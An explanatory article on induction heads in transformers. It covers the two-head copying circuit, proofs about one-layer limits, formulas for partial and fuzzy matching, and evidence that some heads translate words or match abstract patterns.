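# Fuzzy and compositional induction heads: semantic matching and multi-step pattern lookup in transformers

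## How does an ordinary induction head work?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. When the current word has appeared earlier in the text, the head finds the word that followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that word again. For example, it completes the sequence A B … A with B, where each letter stands for a word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and explained how they work in very small models. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithm a trained network runs.

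Later researchers have asked whether the same mechanism can be extended beyond exact repetition. A fuzzy induction head would match A with something similar, such as its French translation. A compositional induction head would take part in a chain of lookups, where the result of one starts the next.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials.

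Between input and output, each position has a long vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which normally contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Every component takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. An early layer's output therefore stays available to later layers unless another component removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head usually works in 64 or 128, so different heads have room to add information without overwriting each other's. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the vector into logits.

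Only attention heads move information from one position to another. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ measures how well they match, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

$$A_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

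The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. In a model that predicts text from left to right, $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$.

Elhage and colleagues group these four matrices into two products, which they call the QK and OV circuits. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Because the two are separate, a head could attend based on one property of a token and copy another.

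### Two heads, one lookup

Given the prompt "Mr Dursley smiled at Mr", with each word as one token, a model with an induction head will favour "Dursley" as the sixth word. It needs two attention heads in different layers to do this.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 ("Dursley"), it attends to position 1 ("Mr"), and its OV circuit copies the identity of "Mr" into the residual stream at position 2. That stream now encodes, in separate subspaces, that the current token is "Dursley" and the previous token was "Mr". Likewise, the stream at position 3 ("smiled") encodes that the previous token was "Dursley".

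The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, "Mr". It forms its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key represents the preceding token. The key at position 2 represents "Mr", the key at position 3 "Dursley" and the key at position 4 "smiled". The query therefore matches the key at position 2, and most of the attention goes there rather than to position 1, where "Mr" itself appears. The OV circuit then reads "Dursley" from position 2 and writes a vector into position 5 that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for "Dursley". If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

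The algebra is short. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$. After the previous-token head has run, the residual stream at position $j$ contains $e_{t_j} + W_{OV}^{prev}\, e_{t_{j-1}}$, and the induction head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains the term

$$e_{t_i}^T \; W_{QK}^{ind} \; W_{OV}^{prev} \; e_{t_{j-1}}$$

This term must be large when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token and small otherwise. The induction head's OV circuit must also raise the logit of each token the head attends to. To test both conditions, Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the corresponding vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrices, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. In their two-layer model, every induction head scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues in both matrices. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect, because a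 matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores.

The circuit is visible in the weights of a still smaller trained model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to recall the label that had followed an item earlier in the input. The first layer's position-to-position scores peaked just off the diagonal, so each position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the queried item against what the first layer had retrieved, and the output matrix returned the token the second layer found.

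Induction heads in models trained on real text can do more than match exact tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. His group replaced the attention scores of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised rule and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. For the previous-token head, strict attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added 10%. Roughly a quarter of what this head's attention contributed therefore lay outside exact matching, even in such a small model. Elhage and colleagues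 also corrected their own account after the discovery of a software bug, reporting that two of their induction heads drew on an additional head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the key at position 2 can depend only on the token "Dursley" and its position, so no query can identify it as following "Mr". A head in an earlier layer must copy information about "Mr" one position to the right before the lookup.

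One-layer models use a cruder mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues describe as skip-trigrams. A head attends from the current token to an earlier one and raises the probability of a third, as in "keep … in mind". Because separate circuits handle attention and output, the head cannot tie all three tokens together. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Skip-trigrams also depend on which words appeared together in the training data, whereas the induction rule holds for any A and B.

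In the induction heads task, a model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision can do this for inputs of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

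The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index and wants the bit at that index, and Alice may send a single message. Since she does not know the index, she must send at least $k$ bits. The two can build an input for the transformer by placing one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. Bob uses a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other bit, and a final question mark ends the sequence. The correct induction output at the end is then the bit Bob wants. In a single layer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of sums over positions, and Alice can compute her share of those sums without knowing Bob's. She can therefore send him a summary of roughly $hmp$ bits from which he completes the computation. If the transformer solves the task, Bob gets his bit from that summary, so $hmp$ cannot be much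 smaller than $k$.

The theorem concerns how the required size of a one-layer model grows with input length, and it does not settle what a particular model can do. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a window of 8,192 tokens, so $h \times m$ alone exceeds $n$ and the bound does not exclude a one-layer solution. Olsson and colleagues found by experiment that their one-layer models never formed induction heads.

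Olsson and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at position $j-1$, in proportions that the head learns in training:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which ordinary one-layer models do not, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier in training than usual.

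### Composition through keys and through queries

Two heads compose when the later head uses the earlier head's output. The circuit above relies on key composition, because the previous-token head's output enters the induction head's keys.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different route in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that uses query composition. In the example, an early head at position 5 attends to the earlier "Mr" at position 1 and copies that token's position into the residual stream at position 5. The induction head builds its query from the copied position, shifted forward by one, and attends to position 2. The early head therefore matches "Mr" with "Mr", whereas with key composition the induction head does the matching itself. The query route requires a model that stores positions in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Many other transformers add position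 information only while computing attention, for instance through rotary embeddings, so they cannot use this route.

Heads can also compose through values, when a later head passes on information that an earlier head has moved. For example, two previous-token heads in a row would fetch the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues found that these combinations contributed little in their two-layer model. They suspected that larger models use them more, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

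### Scoring heads on random tokens

Tracing weights by hand is impractical in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They score each head on two properties.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a compact formula for a random sequence of length $L$ that appears twice:

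$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\; i-L+1}$$

With $L = 50$, the token at position 60 also occurred at position 10, and the formula uses the attention from position 60 to position 11. A score of 1 means the head always puts its full attention on the token after the earlier occurrence.

The copying score measures how strongly a head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues compute the effect of the head's output on the logits, subtract the average and discard the negative values. They then calculate the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token rather than to other tokens in the sample, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. A head must both match prefixes and copy tokens to count as an induction head, since many heads copy tokens without matching prefixes.

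The test uses repeated random tokens because ordinary text gives a head other ways to predict the next word. After "Barack", a head might raise "Obama" because the pair is common in the training data, or because it attends to any earlier name that would fit. In random tokens no word predicts another, so the only way to do well on the second copy is to use the first. However, the score covers only exact repetition, in text unlike anything the model normally processes. A high score also doesn't show which mechanism produces the behaviour. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that heads can show the behaviour through arrangements more complicated than the two-head circuit, although the same name is used for both.

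### Tools for testing what a head does

Ablation replaces a head's output with zero or with its average over many texts. If predictions get worse, the head mattered on those texts, but the drop alone is not enough to determine how. Details of the procedure can hide a head's role. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a version that keeps all attention weights at their values from the intact model. Removing a previous-token head then leaves the induction head's attention unchanged, so the test misses the previous-token head's main contribution.

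A small drop after ablating a head is also weak evidence that the head does nothing, because later components may compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. The study found compensation on general training text across several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

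Activation patching is more selective. A researcher saves some internal values from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. Suppose the clean prompt is "Mr Dursley smiled at Mr" and the corrupted one is "Dr Dursley smiled at Mr", where the final word has no earlier match. Inserting the clean output of the previous-token head at position 2 into the corrupted run should restore the prediction "Dursley". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and it shows that the inserted values are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts values from the corrupted run into the clean one, and shows which values the model needs to keep the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. If two heads can each do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. A refinement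 called path patching passes the change to only one later component, so a researcher can check whether one head feeds another.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and its results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing how the prompt is corrupted or how success is measured can also change which components appear important.

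Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens' logits the output raises, without intervening on the model. This takes little compute and is often informative, but it misses the head's effects through later layers, as Aoyama and colleagues note. A previous-token head could look useless by this measure even when an induction head depends on it entirely.

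### Two meanings of in-context learning

Induction heads attracted attention mainly as a possible explanation of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict later text better without any change to its weights. The term "in-context learning" has two meanings, and Olsson and colleagues use it for the fall in loss along a text. In their models, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.5. This improvement was nearly the same in tiny models and in one with 13 billion parameters.

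Most of this improvement appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Aoyama and colleagues later found that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, but model size does not.

Ablations are stronger evidence than the timing that induction heads contribute to the falling loss. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in small models without MLPs. For small models with MLPs, they consider their ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main cause, and they did not run ablations on their large models.

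The other meaning of in-context learning, which became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3, is success on few-shot prompts, which show a few worked examples of a task and then a new case. Exact induction can fail badly on these prompts. In "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the current token is the arrow, so an exact induction head would promote "cold" and "short", the tokens that followed earlier arrows. The right answer is "slow". Olsson and colleagues conjectured that heads of the same family that match by similarity are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) instead attribute few-shot success to function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

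## How can attention match things that are similar but not identical?

An exact induction head helps only when the current token has appeared before. Often the closest earlier passage is similar to the current one but not identical. It may share some words with it, express the same thing in other words, or follow the same pattern with new items. Researchers call matching in all of these cases "fuzzy", although each requires something different from the model.

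### Three kinds of fuzzy matching

Partial-context matching compares several tokens at once and tolerates some mismatches. Suppose a text contains "the small boy laughed" and later "the tall boy". A head that compares the last two words matches "boy" but not "tall", so it supports "laughed" less strongly than it would after a full match. Each word comparison is still exact, so "tall" is no closer to "small" than "purple" would be. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match loosely over several preceding tokens in this way.

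Attention can match different words by meaning when their vectors are similar, as with "doctor" and "physician", or "cat" and its French translation "chat". The token embeddings or earlier layers must already have given these words similar vectors.

Attention can match items by role, meaning their place in a pattern. In "la ba la, mi to mi, ke du", the next syllable should be "ke". The current token, "du", is new and shares no meaning with any earlier token. It corresponds to "ba" and "to" only because each comes second in its group. The embedding of "du" can't encode that position, so earlier layers must compute it from the surrounding tokens, as they do for heads that carry over a rule.

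These kinds are easy to confuse in experiments. Two sentences with the same meaning often share names, numbers and punctuation, so a head that matches only part of the context can appear to match meaning. The prefix-matching score cannot separate them because it is measured on repeated random text, where every match is exact and complete.

### Why attention gives graded scores

A head scores an earlier position by the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$. This product changes gradually as the key changes. For two keys $k$ and $k'$,

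$$|q \cdot k - q \cdot k'| \le \|q\| \, \|k - k'\|$$

where the double bars denote length. If two tokens have nearly the same key, a head cannot score one high and the other low unless the query is long enough to magnify the small difference. Attention therefore tolerates near matches by default, and exact matching requires large weights.

The softmax determines how much attention a near match receives relative to an exact one. If one position scores $d$ higher than another, it receives $e^d$ times as much attention. Suppose all queries and keys have length 1 and the head multiplies their dot products by a scale $\beta$, which represents the size of its weights. An exact match then scores $\beta$, and a near match with a dot product of 0.9 scores $0.9\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the near match receives 37% as much attention as the exact one. At $\beta = 50$, it receives less than 1% as much.

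An attention head with 64 dimensions can have at most 64 mutually perpendicular keys, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some keys must overlap. Each token can still match itself best, so scaling up the attention scores enough recovers exact matching.

This holds only when the text contains an exact match. Otherwise, a large scale concentrates attention on the closest candidate, even if it is a poor match. To ignore near matches, the head needs a fallback that outscores them, such as the first token of the text. How widely a head spreads its attention therefore doesn't show whether it accepts non-identical items, since it can put all its attention on one position and still have matched two different words.

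### A formula for partial matches

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) derives what an induction circuit computes when its weights are not extremely large. The paper uses Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sequences where the next token's probabilities depend only on the previous $k$ tokens. Each sequence has its own table of probabilities, which the model must estimate from that sequence. The obvious method is to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and count what came next. When $k$ is large, such occurrences are rare, and the method gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed those $k$ tokens. Earlier analyses studied induction heads in the limit where they do exactly this counting.

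Let the sequence be $x_1, \dots, x_T$, with $x_{T+1}$ to predict. For each earlier position $s$, the circuit compares the $k$ tokens before $s$ with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. The match mask is the set of places where they agree:

$$M_s = \{\, r \in \{1, \dots, k\} : x_{T-r+1} = x_{s-r} \,\}$$

At $r = 1$, this compares the latest token with the one just before $s$. At $r = 2$, it compares the tokens one place further back. Each place has a weight $\beta_r$, and position $s$ receives attention in proportion to

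$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big)$$

Every further agreement thus multiplies the attention by $e^{\beta_r}$. The predicted probability of a token $m$ is the share of attention on positions that hold $m$:

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = m} w_s}{\sum_s w_s}$$

To prove that a two-layer transformer can compute this, D'Angelo and colleagues specify its weights. The first layer has $k$ heads. Head $i$ copies the token $i$ places back, so the first head is an ordinary previous-token head. Position $s$ then holds $x_s, x_{s-1}, \dots, x_{s-k}$, each in a separate block of the residual stream. Each block is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for its token and 0 everywhere else.

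The second layer's single head compares the block for $x_{T-r+1}$ in the query with the block for $x_{s-r}$ in the key, using the matrix $\beta_r I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, so each comparison adds $\beta_r$ or 0 to the score. The softmax exponentiates the total, and the head copies the token at $s$. With $k = 1$, this is the standard induction circuit.

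Suppose that $k = 2$ and both places have the same weight $\beta$. The sequence contains one full match, after which X appeared, and six half matches, after which Y appeared. At twenty further positions neither place agrees, and these hold other tokens. The total weights are $e^{2\beta}$ for X, $6e^{\beta}$ for Y and 20 for the rest, which gives these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | X (one full match) | Y (six half matches) | Other tokens (twenty non-matches) |
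|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At $\beta = 0$, the context has no effect, so the prediction depends only on how often each token has appeared. X overtakes Y when $e^{\beta}$ exceeds 6, which happens at $\beta$ of about 1.8. As $\beta$ grows further, the single full match receives almost all of the probability, and the circuit returns to counting exact matches.

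The same formula can be read as a mixture of predictions from contexts of different lengths. Set $\gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$. A position with $n$ agreements has weight $(1 + \gamma)^n$, which expands to 1 for the position itself, $\gamma$ for each agreeing place, $\gamma^2$ for each agreeing pair, and so on. In the example at $\beta = 2$, 34% of the prediction's weight comes from two-token contexts, 43% from one-token contexts and 23% from overall frequencies. If the full match were missing, the two-token part would be zero and all the weight would come from the shorter contexts.

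Statistical language models used similar mixtures long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing (1980) fixes the proportions in advance, whereas the transformer's proportions depend on the matches in each sequence. The older method also shortens a context only by dropping its oldest tokens, while the transformer formula counts matches with gaps, where an older token matches but the latest one does not.

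### The beginning-of-sequence token as a pseudo-count

Many models place a special token at the start of every text. In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, its vector has the same entry, $1/|V|$, for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. It therefore receives the same score $\kappa$ whatever the current context, and copying it gives equal support to every token:

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\, x_s = m} w_s}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s w_s}$$

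The extra term is a pseudo-count, an imaginary observation of every token that keeps the model from becoming certain after a few real ones. If $\beta$ becomes very large and $\kappa$ equals $k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$, partial matches drop out and the formula approaches

$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of full matches, $N(m)$ is the number of those followed by $m$, and $\alpha$ is the pseudo-count. With five tokens in the vocabulary, $\alpha = 1$, and a single full match, followed by X, the formula gives X a probability of 2/6 and each of the other four tokens a probability of 1/6. Plain counting would give X a probability of 1.

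### What trained models did

D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on chains with $k = 2$ and five tokens. In one version of the task, they drew the next-token probabilities for each two-token context independently, so a half match carries no information about the current context. The best possible predictor in this version counts full matches and adds a pseudo-count.

Without a beginning-of-sequence token, the trained models spread their attention over full and half matches, and their predictions were close to optimal. A circuit with $\beta$ fixed at 100 did much worse on short sequences, where full matches are scarce. With the token, the trained models attended to full matches and the token instead of half matches. So in this task, half matches had substituted for the pseudo-count.

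In the other version, contexts that end in the same token have similar next-token probabilities, so half matches are informative. The trained models attended to half matches even when they had the special token, and they outperformed every fixed pseudo-count tested. The hand-specified circuit, in which training could adjust only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did as well as the fully trained models. Agreement on the latest token received more weight than agreement on the older one. This weighting fits how the researchers generated the data, but they have not proved it optimal.

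A standard transformer with learned embeddings and an MLP developed the same attention pattern, so the behaviour does not depend on keeping tokens in separate blocks. The evidence that trained models use this mechanism comes from their weights, attention and predictions, not from ablation or patching. The theorem covers two-layer transformers and synthetic sequences, but in Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, attention also grows with the length of the match.

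### From identical tokens to similar ones

The comparisons in these models are exact because the task treats all tokens alike. Renaming the tokens leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, so no two different tokens are more alike than any other two. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an idealised form of gradient descent preserves this symmetry if the initial weights have it. Each matrix that compares tokens must then have one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. The off-diagonal value adds the same constant to every score, which the softmax cancels, so the attention weights depend only on whether the tokens being compared are identical.

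Natural language has no such symmetry. The words that follow "doctor" are much like those that follow "physician", and quite unlike those that follow "purple". To illustrate matching by meaning, one can replace the identity matrix with a similarity matrix $S$, whose entry $S_{ab}$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and smaller the less similar they are:

$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \, S_{x_{T-r+1},\, x_{s-r}}\Big)$$

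This example is not part of the theorem. Take $k = 1$, $\beta = 4$ and the current token "cat". Suppose "chat" appeared once, just before "noir", and has similarity 0.8 to "cat". Ten other positions follow words with similarity 0 to "cat". The position of "noir" has weight $e^{3.2}$, about 24.5, and the other ten have a total weight of 10, so "noir" receives 71% of the attention. With the identity matrix, it would receive 9%, the same as any other position. If "cat" itself had also appeared once, the token after it would receive 61% and "noir" would receive 28%.

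In a real model, the corresponding scores come from the embeddings, the previous-token head and the induction head's QK circuit. Words with similar embeddings tend to match unless the heads' weights separate them. A head that matches words by meaning may still copy verbatim, which would promote "noir" in an English sentence. To promote "black" instead, the OV circuit or a later layer must translate the word.

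*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with MLPs can efficiently implement an induction head that compares sequences of several tokens using any similarity function that meets certain regularity conditions. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a language model learns them in training.

### Learning to match without exact copies

Transformers can learn to match similar vectors when no exact match is available. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced tokens with vectors of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. For each example, they generated a context $e_1, \dots, e_T$, chose a hidden position $t_0$ and made the query a noisy version of the vector there:

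$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi$$

In this formula, $C$ is a fixed matrix and $\xi$ is random noise. The model had to predict the next vector, $e_{t_0+1}$, after a fixed linear transformation and more noise. In one setting, the context had 8 vectors of 16 numbers each, and $C$ shrank the chosen vector to about 69% of its length before the noise was added. The model could not memorise pairs, because every example used new vectors. It could identify the chosen vector only by its correlation with the query, since all context vectors had the same distribution.

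A two-layer transformer solved the task with the standard circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. The scores for both heads rose from chance level to nearly 1 as the loss dropped. Gonon and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 32 layers, up to 1,024 vectors per context and up to 1,024 numbers per vector. Training failed in some settings, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both heads. The standard circuit therefore needs no additional parts to match items that are similar but not identical.

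The mechanism also transferred to other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the inner layers of a trained model and fitted new input and output layers for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters often used to test few-shot classification. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train one from scratch. On the original task, recurrent, state-space and convolutional networks of similar size, all without attention, levelled off at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps.

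These vectors have no meaning, so the experiment concerns similarity in general. The same mechanism can match words by meaning only if the model represents related words with correlated vectors.

Gonon and colleagues also examined why attention becomes concentrated on one position. They used a simpler task, in which the query is an exact copy of a context vector, and fixed the first layer as a perfect previous-token head. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, if gradient descent drives the loss to zero, the matching weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the correct match from the others by the widest margin. In some experiments, the weights had reached a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with that direction when training ended.

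Sharp attention suits this task because only one position holds the answer, so any attention elsewhere adds error. In the Markov chains of D'Angelo and colleagues, by contrast, a single full match is weak evidence, so attending to other positions can improve the estimate. How sharply a trained head matches should therefore depend on how useful near matches were in its training data.

### Fuzzy matching on real text

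In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) tested whether fuzzy matching helps with real text, using a hand-built module that searches the preceding text for similar passages. The module combines exact matching of token sequences with fuzzy matching, which uses a neural network to measure similarity. Their model predicted the next token correctly up to 25 percentage points more often than other interpretable models, and considerably narrowed the gap to large language models. It also improved predictions of brain activity in fMRI recordings by 20%.

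These results show that the algorithm is useful, but not that language models use it, since Kim and colleagues designed the matching rule instead of finding it in a trained network. The main reported gain also comes from exact and fuzzy matching together, so it can't be credited to fuzzy matching alone.

Adam Scherlis's replication, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, offers some evidence from trained language models. His idealised induction head came closer to the real one when it also counted two-token matches. This fits the idea that a longer match attracts more attention, as in the formula for partial contexts. Exact matches left a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained. That quarter could reflect matching by meaning, but the test did not identify its source.

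Scherlis found clearer signs of similarity in the OV circuit, which copies tokens with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens", so attending to one word also raises the scores of related words. The OV circuit determines what the head writes, so this doesn't establish that the head also finds earlier words by meaning. He also reported that the induction head's QK circuit maps the copied previous token back to the usual token embedding. If related words have similar embeddings, this should give them higher match scores than unrelated words, though his short report includes no measurement of the effect.

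Redwood Research later studied a two-layer model without MLPs in more detail. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a simple hypothesis close to the standard account, then refines it. Causal scrubbing replaces the model's internal values with values from other texts that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, then measures how much the model's performance drops. The researchers used this to confirm which components and computations mattered, but even their refined hypotheses were not fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

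## What was the first evidence that induction heads match by meaning?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large language models can complete patterns whose parts are only similar. An exact induction head continues A B … A with B. A fuzzy one would perform

$$A^* \, B^* \; \dots \; A \;\to\; B$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$ in some space of representations. If $A^*$ and $B^*$ are neighbouring words in an English sentence and $A$ is the French for $A^*$, the head would promote the French for $B^*$.

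The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that large models contain such circuits, and that they work in the same way as the two-head circuit in small models, or a similar way. The second is that these circuits perform most in-context learning in large models, where in-context learning means that loss falls over the course of a text. A few good examples could establish the first part, but the second requires measuring how much worse a model predicts without the circuits.

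### Three heads from one large model

Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass their test on repeated random tokens and also do something more abstract on meaningful text. They presented three heads from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

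The two abstract heads have higher prefix-matching scores than the literal one, so a high score does not mean a head matches only identical tokens.

The literal copying head served as a baseline. The test text was the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, followed by a repeat of its first sentences. The head promoted recurring names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son", and then the repeated sentences.

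The researchers tested the translation head on a sentence about the largest temple the speaker had ever seen, written in English, then French, then German. At each word, the head tended to attend to the next word's equivalent in an earlier language. Its attention moved through the earlier sentences roughly in order, but jumped where the languages differ in word order or number of tokens.

These jumps suggest more than a word-by-word lookup. The German sentence ends "den ich je gesehen habe", literally "that I ever seen have", while the English has "I've ever seen". In the German, "ich" (I) is followed by "je" (ever). A head that matched "ich" with "I" and moved one token forward would attend to "'ve". To attend to "ever", it would need more information about the context, which earlier layers would have to supply.

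Direct logit attribution showed that the head's overall contribution was positive, but that it did not always raise the logit of the correct translation, even when it attended to the matching word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further. The attention pattern is evidence of matching by meaning, but it does not show how much of the translation the head itself performs.

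The pattern-matching head worked on invented text in which each line contained two words and a label. The label depended on the categories of the words:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- colour and animal: 2
- colour and fruit: 3

The lines came in random order, for example "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". A simple induction head can't pick out the right label, because every label follows a colon and all earlier labels match equally well. To find the right one, a head must use the categories of the two words before the colon. Earlier layers have to move that information to the current colon, for the query, and to the earlier labels, for the keys.

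From the colon in "January bird:", the head attended mainly to the label for "April fish", which shares no word with the current line. It gave less attention to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label. Across similar problems, about 65% of the attention from the colons went to correct positions. Evenly spread attention over the labels would put about 25% there if the four templates were equally common.

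The formula for partial matches helps to interpret the 65%. As an illustration, suppose the head compares categories instead of tokens, each agreement multiplies attention by $e^\beta$, and all attention goes to labels. With equally common templates, the correct labels receive a share of

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + 2e^{\beta} + 1} = \left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}\right)^2$$

This equals 65% when $e^\beta$ is about 4.2. Lines that agree in one category then receive 31% of the attention, split between two wrong labels, and lines that agree in neither receive 4%. The correct label would still get about four times as much attention as either of those two labels. Once the head has found a correct line, it only has to copy the label to complete this task, whereas translation requires a different word from the one attended to.

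### Why would one head do both jobs?

Olsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why heads that copy random tokens also match more abstract patterns. One is that the head follows a general rule, and literal copying is a special case of it. For instance, translating an English sentence into English gives the same sentence. In repeated random text, the closest match to a token is normally its own earlier occurrence, so a head that matches by similarity behaves like one that matches exactly.

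The other explanation is that the head copies literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and behaves more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. Those layers might, for example, give an English word and its French translation nearly the same vector. If this is right, removing the earlier layers' contributions to the head's input should stop the translation but leave literal copying intact. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test, and they considered full reverse engineering of these heads out of reach.

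The post *some common confusion about induction heads* also raises the suspicion that some heads may process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when random tokens leave nothing else to use. The scores would then measure the fallback rather than what the head usually does. The post gives the translation head as an example of behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the scores.

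Later studies of Anthropic's Claude models give some support to the idea that abstract inputs matter. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) broke down attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5 into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that researchers can interpret. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or corresponding items in two lists. This order fits the abstraction coming from earlier layers, since later heads receive more processed inputs.

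In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention score came mainly from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then promoted a line break, as it would in a literal induction head. This head matches by sound rather than meaning, but it shows that a QK circuit can be fuzzy while the OV circuit copies exactly.

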